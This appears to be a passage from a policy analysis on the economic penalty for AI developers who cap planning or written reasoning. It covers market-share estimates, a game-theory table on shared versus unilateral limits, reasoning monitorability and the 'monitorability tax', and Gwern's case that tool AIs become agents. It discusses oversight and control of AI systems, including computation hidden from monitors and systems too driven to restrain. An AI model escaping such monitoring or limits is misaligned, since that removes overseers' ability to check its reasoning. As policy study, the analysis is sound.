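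These losses are larger than most companies would suffer. OpenRouter's customers are the most likely to switch, since they can change models by editing one line of code. A bank that has spent months testing a model would not drop it for a rival's slightly better one. ChatGPT users rarely compare models, though OpenAI can move them to a new one overnight.

Sensitivity to capability also varies by use. Zhang and colleagues' estimates, which cover the period up to May 2025, range from 3.0 for programming to 0.5 for trivia. If a developer with a small share of each market fell seven months behind, it would lose about 84% of its programming traffic and 28% of its trivia traffic. In translation, leading models lost no measurable share as they aged, perhaps because translators were still adopting them.

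A developer that lost half its market share might still grow, because the market itself is growing quickly. OpenRouter's market grew about twelvefold during a leading model's first year, so the typical leading model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start. But the developer's rivals would grow much faster and could spend the extra revenue on chips and research. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a firm 0.3 standard deviations behind invested almost nothing, while a firm equally far ahead invested enough to keep up with the frontier. If real companies behave like this, a limit that sets a developer back three and a half months today could eventually force it out of the competition.

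### What might soften the loss

A capped model is cheaper to use. Reasoning tokens make up most of the bill, so a cap that removed half of them would cut the bill by almost half. If customers responded as they do when the list price is halved, the developer that was three and a half months behind would have about 21% of the market instead of 14%.

Another of Zhang and colleagues' estimates is even more favourable to a developer that limits planning. At equal capability, price and speed, a reasoning model had only about a seventh of the share of a model without reasoning, a gap they attribute to the extra tokens that reasoning uses. Taken literally, this means that dropping reasoning would make up for about eight months of lost capability, which is hard to believe. Benchmark scores may reflect more reasoning than customers use in practice, which would make reasoning models look less popular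 than they should be for their capability. When Zhang and colleagues allowed one developer's models to compete more closely with each other, the advantage of dropping reasoning shrank to about three months.

A stronger reason to discount these savings is that a customer who wants a cheap, quick answer can usually get one from an uncapped rival by turning down the reasoning effort. The cap would give her nothing new and would take away the option of more reasoning when she needs it. It would attract her only if rivals' lowest settings were still too slow or expensive, or if she didn't want to bother changing a default.

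The developer might do better by using the computation it saves for a larger network or longer training. DeepSeek's results suggest that a larger network would help with recalling facts but would be a poor substitute for reasoning in mathematics. A larger network would also do more computation inside each forward pass, where people can't read it. A developer that capped written reasoning for safety and then compensated with a larger network might therefore make its system harder to monitor.

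In December 2025 OpenAI described running a smaller model for longer as a way to make its reasoning easier to monitor. Its researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, then tested each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned at length could come close to the abilities of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor because more of its reasoning appeared in the text. The tradeoff is more computation and slightly lower ability, which OpenAI called a "monitorability tax" and suggested developers might need to accept as models improve. OpenAI trained each model only once, tested ability only on mathematics, science and coding, and did not account for the longer wait. The proposal also shows that limits on planning can conflict, since a developer that wants reasoning to stay in the text should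 avoid a tight cap on the text's length.

Outside search tools could replace some of the planning that a limit removes. A delivery company's model can pass a list of addresses to a route-finding program, which compares thousands of routes and returns the shortest. People wrote the program's objective and can inspect how it searches. Such tools work well for problems with clear rules, such as routes, timetables and chess positions, but badly for tasks like persuading two departments to share a budget, because nobody can list the possible moves and their results for a program to search.

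The penalty should be smallest where customers care most about speed, as in casual chat and voice assistants. A developer that sold mainly to those customers might lose almost nothing from a cap on planning. In programming, most of the estimated loss would remain.

### Limiting alone and limiting together

Most of these losses occur because customers can go to a rival that has no limit. In the example below, developers A and B each have 40% of a market worth 100 units, and freely downloadable open-weight models have the rest. Staying in business costs each developer 25 units. A developer that limits planning falls seven months behind, and Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the resulting market shares. The other numbers are invented, so the table does not forecast anyone's profits.

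| | B sets no limit | B limits planning |
|---|---|---|
| **A sets no limit** | A earns 15, B earns 15 | A earns 34, B loses 14 |
| **A limits planning** | A loses 14, B earns 34 | A earns 11, B earns 11 |

If only A limits planning, its market share falls from 40% to 11%, which is too little to cover its costs, while B's rises to 59%. If A, B and the makers of open-weight models all limit planning, their shares stay the same, but customers buy less because the models are less capable. In the table, the market is assumed to shrink to 90 units, which leaves A and B each with revenue of 36 and a profit of 11. Each loses 4 units of profit, compared with the 29 that A loses by limiting planning alone.

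On these numbers, the developers would rather have no limit, because each gets 15 without one and 11 with one. They need some other reason to want a limit, such as safety. Suppose each values the reduction in risk at 10 units if both limit planning and at 5 if only one does. A shared limit is then worth 21 to each, more than the 15 they get without one. But if A limits planning, B gets 39 by refusing and only 21 by doing the same. If A does not, B gets 15 by refusing and loses 9 by limiting planning alone. Both want the shared limit, but neither will adopt it without some assurance that the other will comply.

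Zhang and colleagues used their own estimates to make a similar comparison for firms that stop improving their models altogether. A firm that stopped alone would lose about 87% of its market share in a year. If every company selling closed models stopped, each would still lose about 41%, because customers would move to open-weight models, which would keep improving.

A shared limit could fail if it left out open-weight models. Since January 2026, these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. An agreement that set closed models back by seven months would put them behind open-weight models, which anyone can download. In the example with A and B, a limit on only those two developers would raise the open-weight share from 20% to 56% and leave both with a loss. Rules for open-weight models are also harder to enforce, because people can retrain a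 downloaded model to remove a restriction.

Users would bear much of the loss even if every developer complied. Zhang and colleagues calculate that under standard pricing, an improvement in capability is worth 17% more to society than to the company that makes it, because customers keep much of the benefit. By this measure companies invest too little in better models, so slowing them all down would make things worse. The calculation leaves out any harm the models might cause, which is the reason to consider a limit.

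Companies may also support a shared limit just to save money. In Zhang and colleagues' model, firms acting as a cartel would release new versions less often than competing firms, because they would save the cost of racing one another. A regulator would have to check that an agreement to limit planning did not become an agreement to spend less on research.

### The case that restricted systems will lose

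Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that any limit on planning will be unstable. The essay responds to a proposal that Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist, made in 2011. Karnofsky observed that software such as Google Maps works out which action would best meet a goal, then displays the result for a person to use or ignore. He called such software a tool, in contrast to an agent, which also carries out the action. He thought even very capable AI could remain a tool and would be much safer that way.

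The first of Gwern's two objections is economic. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which implies that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose an agent works for 50 minutes and then waits 10 minutes for a person to approve the next stage. A rival's agent that needs no approval takes 50 minutes, so the approval adds a fifth to the time. If both agents become ten times faster, the rival takes 5 minutes and the supervised agent takes 15, or three times as long. A ban on long plans would therefore put a developer at a greater disadvantage as agents improved, even if the ban never changed.

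People may also introduce mistakes. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of chess programs. At first the players chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later they picked among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were decided more and more by the humans' errors, sometimes a slip of the mouse.

Gwern's second objection is that agents will also be better at thinking. A system that can choose what to look at, how long to compute and what data to learn from will learn more than one that only uses what it is given. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned to imitate strong human players from records of their games, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained. His proof of the general point is that an agent can always choose only to answer, as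 a tool does, so it can match any tool when other actions are useless and beat it when they help.

Much of what Gwern predicted has come true. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, the method he expected to win, and they compete to sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that companies build agents because users want them. It adds that engineers can't make a capable system docile just by wanting to, because training it to be effective also makes it more driven. If that is right, a developer might accept the commercial penalty for limiting planning and still fail to limit it.

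The proof is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, as Gwern acknowledges, and compares only how well the two systems do their task. A buyer may pay for a system because it can't do certain things. For example, an accounting program that can send payments by itself can do everything that one requiring two signatures can, yet many companies insist on the signatures because they can't be sure that the program, or whoever gains control of it, will always choose correctly when to pay.

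Chess is also a favourable case for removing people, because its goal is fixed and the result shows who played better. But when an agent reorganises a company's files, the person approving its plan is often the only one who knows what the company wants, so her approval adds information as well as delay.

### Why the penalty may be smaller

Customers want results, so they would probably accept less planning, such as Astra's shorter written reasoning, if the answers were as good. A developer that limits planning would therefore probably avoid a penalty if it got equally good results another way, such as through better training data or an outside search program, but not if it accepted worse results, because its customers have no reason to care why a rival's model is better.

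The loss from restricting a feature can also differ from the gain from adding it. Cars changed how people live, but a 70 mph speed limit gives up very little of that benefit because most journeys don't require going faster. A limit on planning might similarly rule out week-long plans but leave the hour-long ones that make up most of the work. The loss can also exceed the original gain once people depend on the feature. Removing the lift from a four-storey building would have been a nuisance when lifts were new, but cities have since built towers that are useless without them. Companies are now organising their work around agents that run unattended, so a ban on long plans would probably do more harm in 2028 than it would have in 2025.

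Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks "the pressure will always be there". Liability could counter that pressure. Suppose an unrestricted agent saves a company $60,000 a year more than a restricted one, but has a 1% chance each year of an error that costs $10 million. If the restriction cuts the chance to 0.2%, the expected annual loss falls from $100,000 to $20,000, which makes the restricted agent $20,000 a year cheaper overall. But if strangers bear the cost of the error, rather than the company or its supplier, the unrestricted agent still looks $60,000 a year cheaper.

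His own example of high-speed trading shows both forces. A firm that makes people approve each trade is too slow to compete, so firms dropped that step. In 2012, faulty software at one of these firms, Knight Capital, began trading wildly, and losses mounted faster than staff could stop them. Firms did not go back to having people approve every trade, but regulators do require automatic checks that block orders above set limits. These checks take almost no time, and because every firm must have them, no firm loses customers to a rival that goes without.

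A limit on planning earns buyers' trust only when they can tell that it exists. A customer can watch an agent stop and ask for approval, so a developer could advertise a ban on long plans and charge for it. An auditor with access to the network could confirm that it has no loops. But nobody can yet show a customer that a network has stopped searching among options internally, so a developer that suppressed learned search would have little hope of recovering the cost from customers.
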